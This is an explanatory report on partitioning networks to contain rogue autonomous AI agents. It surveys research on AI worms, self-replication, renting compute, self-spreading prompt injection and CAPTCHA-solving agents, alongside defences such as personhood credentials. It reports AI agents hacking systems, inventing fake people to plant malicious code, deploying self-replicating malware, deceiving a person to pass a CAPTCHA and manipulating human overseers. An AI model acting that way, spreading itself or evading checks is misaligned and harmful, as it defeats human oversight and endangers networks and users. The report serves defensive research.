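# Partitioned networks as a containment strategy against autonomous AI agents online

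## What would be separated from what, and why

In computer networking, a partition is any rule or device that stops or limits traffic between two groups of users or machines. Examples include a company firewall and a forum that turns away anyone who cannot prove they are human. Engineers have long used partitions against hackers and malicious software. As AI agents account for more of the activity on the internet, researchers, companies and governments have recently proposed new partitions, or new uses for old ones.

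An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as browsing, running code and making payments, as well as answer questions. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent released in November 2025, can manage its user's inbox and calendar, run programs and send messages through chat services (Krebs on Security, 2026). Normally, a person has authorised such an agent to act in their name. A rogue agent is one that acts outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it.

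Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, object that the word "rogue" oversimplifies. In their view the risk lies less in machines with intentions of their own than in people giving capable systems ever more consequential permissions. But an agent can be out of control whatever it intends, and in the summer of 2026 several were. In July OpenAI announced that its models had hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had compromised three organisations during tests. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a cyber-security exercise that it had run 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, the agent created fake people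 online to help it get malicious code into an open-source project.

The Record, another security news site, points out that the agent in the AISI case relied mainly on deceiving people, whereas the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were technical break-ins. A partition that stops agents from taking part in an online space as if they were people may therefore do nothing to keep them off the underlying machines, and vice versa. The two problems sometimes overlap. In the AISI case, the fake people were a means of getting code onto other people's computers.

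The reason to put walls on the network is that the traditional approach, confining a dangerous AI where it runs, doesn't cover every threat. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this "box" with protecting whatever the AI might attack, and says the appeal of the second approach is that it would also work against an AI whose owner wants it to do harm. The 2026 incidents give this some support. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, only the Hugging Face case involved an AI breaking out. In the others, the testers had given the agents internet access, by mistake or on purpose, and a box doesn't help against an agent that starts outside it. Developers also can't box an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*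 (2026), a survey, concludes that containment has to include the network around an agent, because the agent inherits the connections of the systems it works in. The experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) indicate that agents also may not stay where they start.

The proposals fall into four kinds: online spaces for humans only, zones for agents, isolation of vital systems, and cutting networks apart in an emergency. The work on emergency cuts was explicitly aimed at rogue AI, and one version of the agent zone was also partly a response to the danger of uncontrolled AI. Human-only spaces come from efforts to stop spam, fraud and fake accounts, and the current plans for isolating vital systems come from efforts to stop state hackers and criminals. These last two were designed for other threats and may or may not work against rogue agents.

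### Spaces for humans only

The motive for this separation is the amount of automated activity online. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that several cybersecurity firms now agree that bots outnumber humans online, although they struggle to say when this happened. One response is what can be called a human-verified enclave, an online space that admits only accounts backed by proof that a real person holds them.

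In January 2026 Forbes reported that a team of fewer than ten people at OpenAI was working on a social network for "real humans only", and had discussed checking users with Apple's Face ID or with the Orb, a device that scans the iris. The Orb belongs to World, a project of the startup Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. In the podcast *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?*, Bateman and Pickles (2026) discuss the Orb as a possible answer to bots and to "slop", or low-quality machine-made content. A more general tool for the same purpose is the personhood credential, a digital token showing that its holder is a real person who has not already enrolled, without revealing who they are. MIT's *3 Questions* explains that the credential combines cryptography with an offline step that only a human can take, and that websites could make its use optional.

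Larger proposals would give humans a separate internet. Charles Hoskinson, who founded the Cardano blockchain, wants an "invitation-only second internet" for humans, according to Bitcoinist's *Hoskinson Says Cardano Will Anchor The Human Internet In The AI Age*. Agents would stay on the open web and run errands there for their users. In Kaptur's *The Coming Great Digital Divide*, Paul Melcher, a consultant in visual technology, similarly imagines a guarded human internet beside a vast store of data for machines. AI systems would keep collecting what people write, but nothing made by AI could enter the human internet. Melcher hopes to protect human culture, and he accepts the end of anonymity as one of the drawbacks.

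None of these plans is meant to contain a rogue agent. An enclave shuts an agent out of a conversation but leaves it free everywhere else. The line between humans and machines is also hard to draw, since people increasingly act through software. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, gives three examples in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026): an executive whose browser summarises the news, a fan who automates a ticket purchase and a visually impaired person with a screen reader. Komaitis and Chowdhury would rather not sort humans from machines. They want every agent to carry a verifiable record of who authorised it, for what and for how long, with a way to withdraw the permission. That may be the better approach to delegated agents, but it helps against a rogue agent only where somebody refuses to deal with agents that lack such a record.

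### Zones for agents

Another approach is to confine the agents rather than the humans. The most developed plans come from researchers at Google DeepMind. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. People build an intentional economy for a purpose, while an emergent one arises as a side effect of many separate decisions to use agents. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the sandbox can affect the world outside, and vice versa.

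An emergent, fully permeable sandbox amounts to agents taking part in the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect this outcome unless something changes. They worry about financial contagion, and their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a large part. One of their remedies is a separate currency for agents, with controls on its exchange for ordinary money. "A fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", they write, because agents have to deal with people and businesses to be worth having.

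They also observe that permeability results from everyone's choices and no single actor controls it, so closing the boundary requires coordination. This seems to be a bigger problem for containment than for financial stability. Closing most of the channels should soften a financial shock, but an agent needs only one open channel to escape.

The second DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to safety rather than economics. It considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any task that humans routinely do, will first appear in a group of narrower agents that pool their skills, and that nobody will notice immediately. It therefore proposes keeping the agents' market separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through vetted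 gateways, and a person would check their code, payments and messages before these took effect in the real world. Each agent would also run in its own smaller sandbox and carry an unforgeable identifier tied to its legal owner.

The paper calls the weak point the leakage problem. The market is valuable only because it can affect the outside world, and every channel it uses to do so is a possible way out. The human checkers may also fail, since a capable system could manipulate them or overwhelm them with requests. The zone contains only agents whose owners chose to register them, so its rules don't cover an agent that goes rogue elsewhere.

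Moltbook is a separate space for AI agents that was not intended to contain them. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it as a social network for agents in late January 2026. Humans were "welcome to observe", according to DW's *Moltbook explained* (2026). Krebs on Security reports that it had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week, and quotes Schlicht's reason for making it: "How can we not give AI a place to hang out." The site did not manage to keep humans to observing, either. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some people were posing as AIs.

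Moltbook gave agents a place to meet but did not cut their other connections, so they could still send email, browse and buy things. In *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity*, Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, fears that such sites could become a breeding ground for rogue AI, because agents that seem safe alone may behave dangerously together. Since the software for making agents and many powerful models are already public, he concludes that only enforceable international limits on AI capabilities will work, rather than better containment.

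### Vital systems and the emergency cut

Walls around vital systems protect operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as valves, turbines and breakers, and do not depend on who is human. On 28 July 2026 CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the FBI, Australia's cyber security centre and other partners on how to isolate such systems in a crisis. The guidance is part of a programme called CI Fortify, which sets no binding rules, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in its alert *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026).

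The guide by the Australian centre ASD's ACSC and its partners (2026) distinguishes separation from isolation. Physically separate networks share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or computers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect and keep the service going. An operator can isolate its systems in stages. In the guide's example, a fictitious electricity company first shuts out remote workers, later cuts every link between its office and control networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. Staff then have to do by hand what connected systems did automatically, and the isolated machines miss their software updates.

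The plan is explicitly meant to stop state-sponsored hackers and cybercriminals, but it carries over to rogue agents more easily than a human-only forum does, because disconnecting a cable stops remote traffic whoever or whatever sent it. Some researchers have already applied the idea to AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses an optimistic paper from RAND, an American research institute, on protecting infrastructure even from a future superintelligence.

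The most drastic idea, also from RAND, is to shut down the global internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines this option, alongside a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and the release of specialised AI tools, for a government facing a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents.

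### Where a wall can stand

These proposals put their walls in different places, and much confusion goes away once the places have names.

| Layer | What the wall controls | Examples | Problem it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Who may open and use an account | Personhood credential; owner-linked identifier for an agent | Posing as a person |
| Content | What people and agents may post or read | Signed proof of human origin; filters for hostile text | Posing as a person; hijacking of agents |
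| Network | Which machines can exchange traffic | Firewall; air gap (no outside connection at all); internet shutdown | Getting onto machines |
| Machine | What a program may do on the computer where it runs | Sandbox; limits on permissions | Getting onto machines, and off them |

At the content layer, Hoskinson would have media carry a cryptographic signature from a verified human, so that readers could filter out anything unsigned. Tomašev and colleagues, in their safety paper, instead want filters to protect the agents from prompt injection, in which someone plants text where an agent will read it and the agent follows it as an instruction. Such a filter might stop someone from turning a well-behaved agent against its owner.

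At the machine layer, the main principle is that the barrier must be placed where the agent cannot alter it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* applies this rule in its own experiments because an agent controls any protection inside its own virtual machine. The same reasoning applies to the other layers. For example, a forum's identity check provides little protection if the agent can tamper with the server that performs it.

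### One agent, three steps

Suppose an agent has escaped its operator's control and is running on a server. It tries to pose as a person in a discussion, break into a hospital's server, and rent more computing power.

On an ordinary website, little stops an autonomous AI agent from joining the discussion. In a human-verified enclave, it needs a personhood credential, which it cannot collect in person. It therefore cannot get an account unless a verified person lends it one or it steals one. A site that checks posts rather than people might instead hide any post that lacks a human signature. But the agent can still go to other sites, so the enclave protects only itself.

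An agent breaking into the hospital's server would not face a personhood check, because it would not need to sign up as a member of anything. Protection depends instead on the network layer, specifically on whether outside traffic can reach the server and how well the hospital guards the connection. A records server that exchanges data all day with laboratories and pharmacies cannot simply go offline. For organisations that depend on internet-facing services, ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that complete isolation may not be feasible and advise a stronger boundary. The hospital therefore has a guarded connection that the agent can attack, while a better-isolated plant would have none. If the agent gets through, the damage depends on what the captured server has permission to do and on segmentation, the division of the hospital's network into zones with controlled paths between them.

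The agent needs only an account and a means of payment to rent computing power. The proposals cover this step worst. Human-only forums and isolated power grids don't affect it. The check would have to happen on the cloud provider's sign-up page, where a personhood credential fits badly because companies and legitimate agents acting for others also rent servers. An identifier tied to a legal owner would fit better, but DeepMind's researchers require one only inside their agent market. Cloud providers outside that market would all have to require one voluntarily, since the agent can rent from any provider that doesn't. Once the rental goes through, the agent has ordinary internet access. Unless the provider notices and closes the account, the emergency shutdown is the only one of the four partitions that could still cut the agent off.

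## How autonomous agents spread between machines and accounts

To spread, an agent has to get its parts running somewhere else. The largest part is the model, whose weights (the numbers that training produced) fill one or more big files. The agent also needs a harness, which is software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools, and a prompt that sets its task. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents that had to move as much as 119 gigabytes of weights to make one copy. According to the essay *personality self replicators*, the text files that define an OpenClaw agent total around 50 kilobytes, over two million times less. An agent may not need to send much more than that if the copy can use a model that somebody else is already running.

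An agent can spread by breaking into machines, by paying for them, by influencing other agents through text, or by having people bring it in. These routes transfer different parts of the agent and face different obstacles, so a barrier that blocks one may leave the others open.

### Breaking into machines

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. WannaCry and earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop each worm by patching the flaws it exploited. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Jonas Guan and colleagues, tested whether an AI agent could overcome this limit by working out a new attack for each machine it reached.

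The team built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, made up of Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices, and released the worm from a single starting point in each of 15 seven-day runs. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor (GPU). The worm started with no information about the network. Each copy searched for machines, looked for a weakness in one, tried to gain administrator control and, if that worked, installed and started another copy there.

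On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained control of 23.1 of the network's 33 hosts (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 of those it controlled (62% of the network). The paper reports that the worm controlled 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the 23.1 hosts divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities.

Only 44% of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, and in most of the failures the model chose a sensible attack but wrote faulty code for it. The worm spread as far as it did because other copies kept retrying machines where the first attempt had failed. Patching also seems to offer less protection than it used to. The team set up three extra machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts when it had access to the published descriptions of these flaws.

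The worm's task was made easier because every host had at least one planted weakness and none ran antivirus software, endpoint detection or an active firewall. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent exploits weak machines that it can reach, and is poor evidence about a monitored network where weak machines are rare. Because the team had only 30 GPUs, all copies in the main runs drew on a shared pool and did not have to set up the model on captured hardware. In a separate test of that step, the agent succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and stronger small models than theirs will follow.

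A worm that must carry its own weights also has to make a working copy of itself. In *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could do this. One open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts. But the agents already had access to the machine that received the copy, so the tests did not cover gaining access to a new machine, which is the step a partition is meant to prevent.

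Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether agents could break into a server and copy a model onto it. The agents had to exploit a flaw in a web application, find login details, transfer the model and its harness, and get the copy to answer requests. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). Both figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

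The 81% measures how well Claude can break into a simple server and install a model there, not whether Claude can escape. The agent in the test had no access to the servers that hold Claude's weights, so it copied the weights of an open-weight Qwen model that the researchers had placed on the attacking machine. Open-weight models did copy themselves, at lower rates. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of the runs that it did not refuse. In one demonstration, it passed through machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single initial prompt, and then the researchers stopped it.

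Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target server in all 36 runs but transferred the weights to it in only 8. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs and transferred the weights in all of them. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came after the break-in, in moving a very large file and installing software. A partition that interfered with bulk transfers would once have targeted the step agents were worst at, but agents are getting better at that step.

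These targets were easy to attack too. Each had one simple flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored in places where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt also included the target's address. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find reachable, vulnerable servers with a suitable GPU, and Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published on 12 October, warns that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across home devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. In the paper's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining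 them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match it by the end of 2026.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) cites figures from the Anthropic work that put the warning in proportion. GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials, but a debugging port on these devices required no password, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound. They also linked 15 real television boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a model of 26 billion parameters across them, which produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a population to take days to double.

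In the Engadget feature *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems, and ordinary malware has infected home devices for years. According to Zhou and Freeman, the new element is that an AI worm could work out how to use a type of device it had never encountered. There would also be no central point from which to shut it down.

How much harm a worm does depends partly on the quality of its attacks. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) consider worms that destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively, and that worst-case versions of the same attacks could have caused around $100 billion. They think the bottleneck is an "elite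 exploit", an attack that works on widely used software, gives the attacker high privileges and needs no action from a user. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

The GovAI report then models what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. It puts the extra expected damage from the first major worm attack at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The inputs come partly from a survey with only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, so the result indicates the order of magnitude at best. The survey closed in January 2026, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing exploits. The median expert expected AI to reach the report's threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster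 expected 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built relied on known flaws, bad configurations and weak passwords rather than an elite exploit, so it needed to find badly maintained machines. A worm with an elite exploit could also enter well-maintained ones. Together, the two findings suggest that AI could make more machines of both kinds vulnerable.

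None of this establishes that an agent would spread on its own initiative, because the researchers in the worm and replication experiments told it to. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to the end of 2025, although the measured ability to self-replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a more recent Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to move a shared piece of software into a different programming language. Their goals conflicted, and they ended up using self-replicating malware against one another. It appears that an agent can turn to such methods during an ordinary programming job, without trying to escape.

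### Buying or renting computing power

An agent with money can rent computers instead of breaking into them. Air and colleagues put the rent for the single processor their smaller models required at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,500 a month. A population of agents could grow this way as long as each copy earned more than it cost.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the fullest account of how agents might spread. In its scenario, a model's weights leave the developer's control through theft or open release. Agents running on that model earn or steal money, buy computing power, start more copies, and spread these across many hidden sites so that the authorities cannot shut them all down. METR calculated that agents with 5% of the market in business email scams would make hundreds of millions of dollars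 a year. At $1.50 an hour per machine, each $100 million would keep about 7,600 single-processor machines running for a year. The calculation assumes that agents could take that share from the human criminals who have it now.

The obstacle to an agent renting machines is the seller's check on new customers. *RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025), a set of tests developed at AISI, found that the leading models of early 2025 could start up machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks. Those models are now old, but the result is still useful because it shows that an agent can be capable of the technical work and still fail a customer check. METR doubted that routine customer checks would hold back a capable agent for long.

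An agent that copies only its text files would need a cheap, ordinary computer for the copy and an account with a company that runs the model. If that company refuses or closes the account, the copy stops working. A worm that runs an open-weight model on stolen processors doesn't depend on such a company, so Guan and colleagues consider service refusals and usage limits irrelevant to it. Many companies also host open-weight models for paying customers, so an agent that uses one of these models could try another company if its account were closed.

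### Passing instructions and habits through text

Agents read a lot of text that other agents have written, and some of it can change what they do. This can happen without a program crossing the network boundary or anyone breaking into a machine.

The clearest demonstration is *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen et al., 2024), which describes a prompt injection that copies itself between email assistants. An assistant stores past messages and searches them when it drafts a reply. If one of those messages contains the injection, the assistant may follow it as an instruction and include the same text in its reply. The recipient's assistant then stores that reply, and the process repeats. Guan and colleagues distinguish this from their own worm because the models in the email case are the environment in which the text spreads and do not plan attacks. The infection can do only what the assistants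 have permission to do, but that may be a lot if they have access to files, contacts and payments.

Agents might also pick up bad behavior from one another even if nobody writes a hostile message. If one agent in a team games the measure of success instead of doing the task, the others can read what it did and may copy it.

Cheating on a task is very different from breaking out of a network, and it may spread between agents unusually easily because it saves effort and brings a reward. It is not known whether a tendency to resist shutdown, for example, would spread the same way. If it did, a zone that admitted only well-behaved agents could still end up with a badly behaved group, because an agent could pass inspection on entry and pick up the tendency inside.

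When a worm spreads, the number of running agents grows, but an instruction or a habit can spread among existing agents without adding new ones. More of those agents then act against their owners' wishes while keeping their accounts, passwords and network connections. A defender who looks for unfamiliar software or unexplained processor use may find nothing.

### Being carried in by people

The simplest way for an agent to get into a network is for an employee to install it. An agent such as OpenClaw needs broad permissions to be of much use. If it malfunctions or follows instructions in a hostile message, it is already inside the network and has all the access its user gave it.

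Other people will release agents deliberately. The open-weight models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests are publicly available, as are the harnesses that ran them, and Air and colleagues expect both states and criminals to have reasons to use self-spreading agents. Halstead and Righetti point out that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected between thousands and tens of millions of systems. Better security then made such attacks too difficult for most individuals, and states have been behind the recent major ones. If AI makes these attacks easier again, Halstead and Righetti expect many actors to launch them.

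An agent can also persuade people to bring code into a network for it. The agent that created fake people in AISI's exercise tried to do this. If its code had gone into a release of the open-source project, users would have downloaded and installed it themselves, through whatever firewalls they had, as they do with any update.

The evidence for this route consists of cases and precedents, without measured success rates like those from the worm experiments. Still, it is unlikely to be the least important route, because organisations already struggle to control which ordinary programs their staff install, and an agent offers its user much more than most programs do.

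### Are large models too heavy to spread?

In 2024, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents replicating on a large scale. Some security specialists think this worry is premature. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins says that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's monitored network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins adds that a model as powerful as Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate at all, and is more worried about human attackers who use agents. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, O'Reilly, another outside expert, accepts that the Palisade study was probably the first to show a model breaking into a server and copying itself there, but does not find this especially remarkable.

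The objection about size is strong for the largest models. A frontier model needs a rack of expensive processors wherever it runs, and most organisations would notice they were hosting one. The objection is weaker for smaller models. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model from a 768-megabyte file, and at the same compression a 9-billion-parameter model would take up about 7 gigabytes, no more than a couple of films. In companies that work with AI, even 100-gigabyte transfers are routine. The worm in the Guan study also did not need a model on every machine. Copies on devices without a GPU could send their queries to a device that had one, so most of the spread involved only the harness.

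Smaller models are also less capable, which is the strongest support for the sceptics' point. Saxton's model had only three rules to follow and three devices to control, yet it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. A model that confused would not work well as a worm. For now an agent has to give up ability to be easy to move, but it gives up less as small models catch up with the large ones of a year or so before. The Anthropic forecast is in effect a guess about when small models will be good enough. Agents that move only their text avoid this trade-off but depend on someone else's model.

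How fast defenders react also matters. Each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. Suspicious traffic helps defenders only if they act on it, and automatic limits on traffic would be more useful here than a report that an analyst reads a week later. A worm that took days to double would leave more time, but the devices on which Zhou and Freeman expect it to live mostly belong to households, where nobody monitors the network.

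The claim that human criminals are the more immediate danger seems right, and METR's account does not contradict it. Whether a person or an agent launched a worm makes little difference to a network-layer barrier, but it matters a great deal for a personhood check, because a criminal who runs a hundred agents can go to an enrolment centre in person.

### What a partition would have to block

| Route | What gets through | What a partition would have to block |
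|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Attack traffic, then a copy of the agent or a link back to its model | Connections to vulnerable machines, large transfers, and queries to unapproved models |
| Paying | A sign-up and a payment | Customers without an accountable owner, at every provider |
| Text | Messages that agents read | Hostile instructions and bad examples, or the messages themselves |
| People | Software, files, devices and permissions | Agents and code that nobody has vetted, whoever brings them |

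Networks need internal barriers as well as a firewall at the edge to contain agents that break into machines. The worm in the Guan study started from a machine it already controlled inside the target network, so a firewall at the edge would have come too late. Blocking traffic back to the model looks promising, because 28 of the 33 machines in that network had no GPU of their own, and a copy on one of them could do little without a connection to a model elsewhere. The block would also have to cover commercial AI services, which many companies now want their staff to use. Blocking large transfers between machines is less reliable, because in some of the Palisade runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead. An elite exploit can pass through any permitted connection that leads to the software it attacks, so only the absence of a connection is sure to stop it. How much imperfect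 partitioning would slow an outbreak depends on how many new infections each copy causes.

Firewalls do not stop an agent that pays for access, so a partition would also have to cover the sign-up pages of cloud companies, model providers and payment services. Checks on customers would have to continue after the sale, because an honest customer's agent can go rogue on a rented machine.

People are difficult to block because they have legitimate access and need it for their work. An organisation can restrict who installs software and examine files before they enter a protected zone. Both measures take time, and employees who find them too slow tend to look for ways around them.

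Text may be the hardest route to block. Agents have to read outside messages to be of much use, so a filter has to let some through. The email experiment suggests that the filter would have to remove a hostile message before the assistant stores it, because a stored message can influence any later reply for which the assistant retrieves it.

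## How a person can prove to be human without being named

Most websites that try to keep machines from opening accounts still use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. The first CAPTCHAs, in the early 2000s, showed distorted letters for users to type. Later ones had users pick photographs from a grid or drag a slider into place.

Anyone willing to pay a little has always been able to get past CAPTCHAs. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) explains that a script can forward the puzzle to a human worker for a fraction of a cent, and that in one test GPT-4, then a text-only model, pretended to have a disability to get a person to solve one. Website operators could tolerate this because they only needed to make mass abuse unprofitable.

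Since then, agents have learned to solve the puzzles themselves. In May 2025, they scored far below human level on the *Open CaptchaWorld* tests. Later that year, the best of three models in Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* passed 60% of trials on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% on the ten puzzle types in Song, Su and colleagues' *HLL*, and read distorted text correctly every time.

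Harder puzzles offer limited protection against AI agents. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 125 puzzles that require spatial reasoning, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. Three of its authors, playing as ordinary users, solved 94.1% of them, taking about half a minute per puzzle. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%. If a website offered a fresh puzzle after each failure, an agent with a 74% success rate would get in within three tries about 98% of the time. The gap between people and models is also likely to shrink. Setting GPT-6 Astra to think for as long as possible raised its score on one of the three test sets from 67.2% to 83.2%. Training on 55,000 solved examples raised a small open-weight model's score from 1.6% to 33.1%. A working CAPTCHA has to generate new puzzles automatically, so anyone who can imitate the generator can produce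 as much training data as they want.

Another option is to watch how a visitor solves the puzzle. When Song and colleagues also checked whether the clicks and drags made sense as a way of reaching the answer, the best agent scored only 45%, and Opus 4.6 fell to 24%. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared 97 people with three AI models on 30 short tasks. On the 13 tasks where people and models scored about equally well, a classifier given only the scores did little better than guessing (0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while one given a record of how each participant went about the task reached 0.88.

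But agents can also practise behaving like humans. On three of the tasks, untrained frontier models' behaviour differed from humans' by 1.07 to 1.65 standard deviations on average. Models trained directly on the measured features differed by only 0.22, but by about 0.66 on tasks they had not practised. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company, so they have some stake in the approach. Checking behaviour can probably hold agents off for a while, provided a website can change its tests faster than agents can train on them.

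Even a puzzle that no machine could solve wouldn't show how many people are behind a website's accounts, because one paid worker can solve puzzles all day and open a new account with each. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party uses many accounts to pose as many people. Requiring an email address or phone number doesn't prevent this, since anyone can get more of them. A selfie with a passport gives the website far more information than it needs, and AI has made such pictures easy to fake.

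### From enrolment to renewal

A personhood credential replaces repeated puzzles with an occasional check, at least part of which happens offline. Adler and colleagues (two of the three lead authors worked at OpenAI) rely on two things they think AI systems cannot do: pass as a person in the physical world, and break modern cryptography. The second also assumes that the mathematical problems behind today's cryptography are hard. Nobody has proved this, but everyone who has tried to solve them quickly has failed.

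The paper sets two requirements. The first is a credential limit. An issuer gives each person at most one credential and takes steps to reduce the damage if people lose, steal or pass on credentials. The second is unlinkable pseudonymity. A user has a separate pseudonym on each website, and neither the issuer nor the websites can trace or connect what the user does, even if they pool their records.

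Suppose Ana wants to join a humans-only forum. She first enrolls with an issuer, such as a government, company or charity, and gives it some evidence that she exists. A passport is enough, because she already completed the offline steps when she got it.

The issuer then checks that Ana has not enrolled before. If it relies on passports, it can look up whether someone has already used her passport number. It has to record that the number has been used, but it doesn't have to record which credential Ana received.

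If the check succeeds, Ana's phone creates a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays on the phone. To finish issuing the credential, the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys.

When Ana signs up to the forum, her phone sends a proof that she holds a key on the list, along with a tag specific to that forum. Together, these show that she is a person on the list and has no account there yet. If she later breaks the rules, the forum can block her tag, and she cannot simply open another account.

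After a set time the credential expires, and Ana has to show again that it is hers. A short lifetime limits what a thief or a buyer can do with a credential. It also helps if Ana loses her phone, because an issuer that has kept no link between her and her key can't tell which key to cancel, but can let the old one expire. The issuer could make recovery easier by storing more about her, but she would have somewhat less privacy. Adler and colleagues leave this choice to each issuer.

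Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one would have great power over who can take part online. The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so a forum that accepts five issuers has to tolerate up to five accounts from the same person. Someone who wanted a thousand fake members would still need the credentials of at least 200 real people, which is much harder than buying a thousand phone numbers.

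### Proving membership without showing the card

Ana could prove that she is on the list by pointing to her entry, but then every website would see the same entry, and the websites could combine their records of her. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a person convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to Ana's colour-blind friend. He holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If she couldn't see a difference, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

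Ana's phone does something similar with numbers, usually in a single message rather than many rounds. It proves, roughly, that she has a private key matching one of the public keys on the list. If the list has 10 million entries, the forum learns only that Ana is one of 10 million people.

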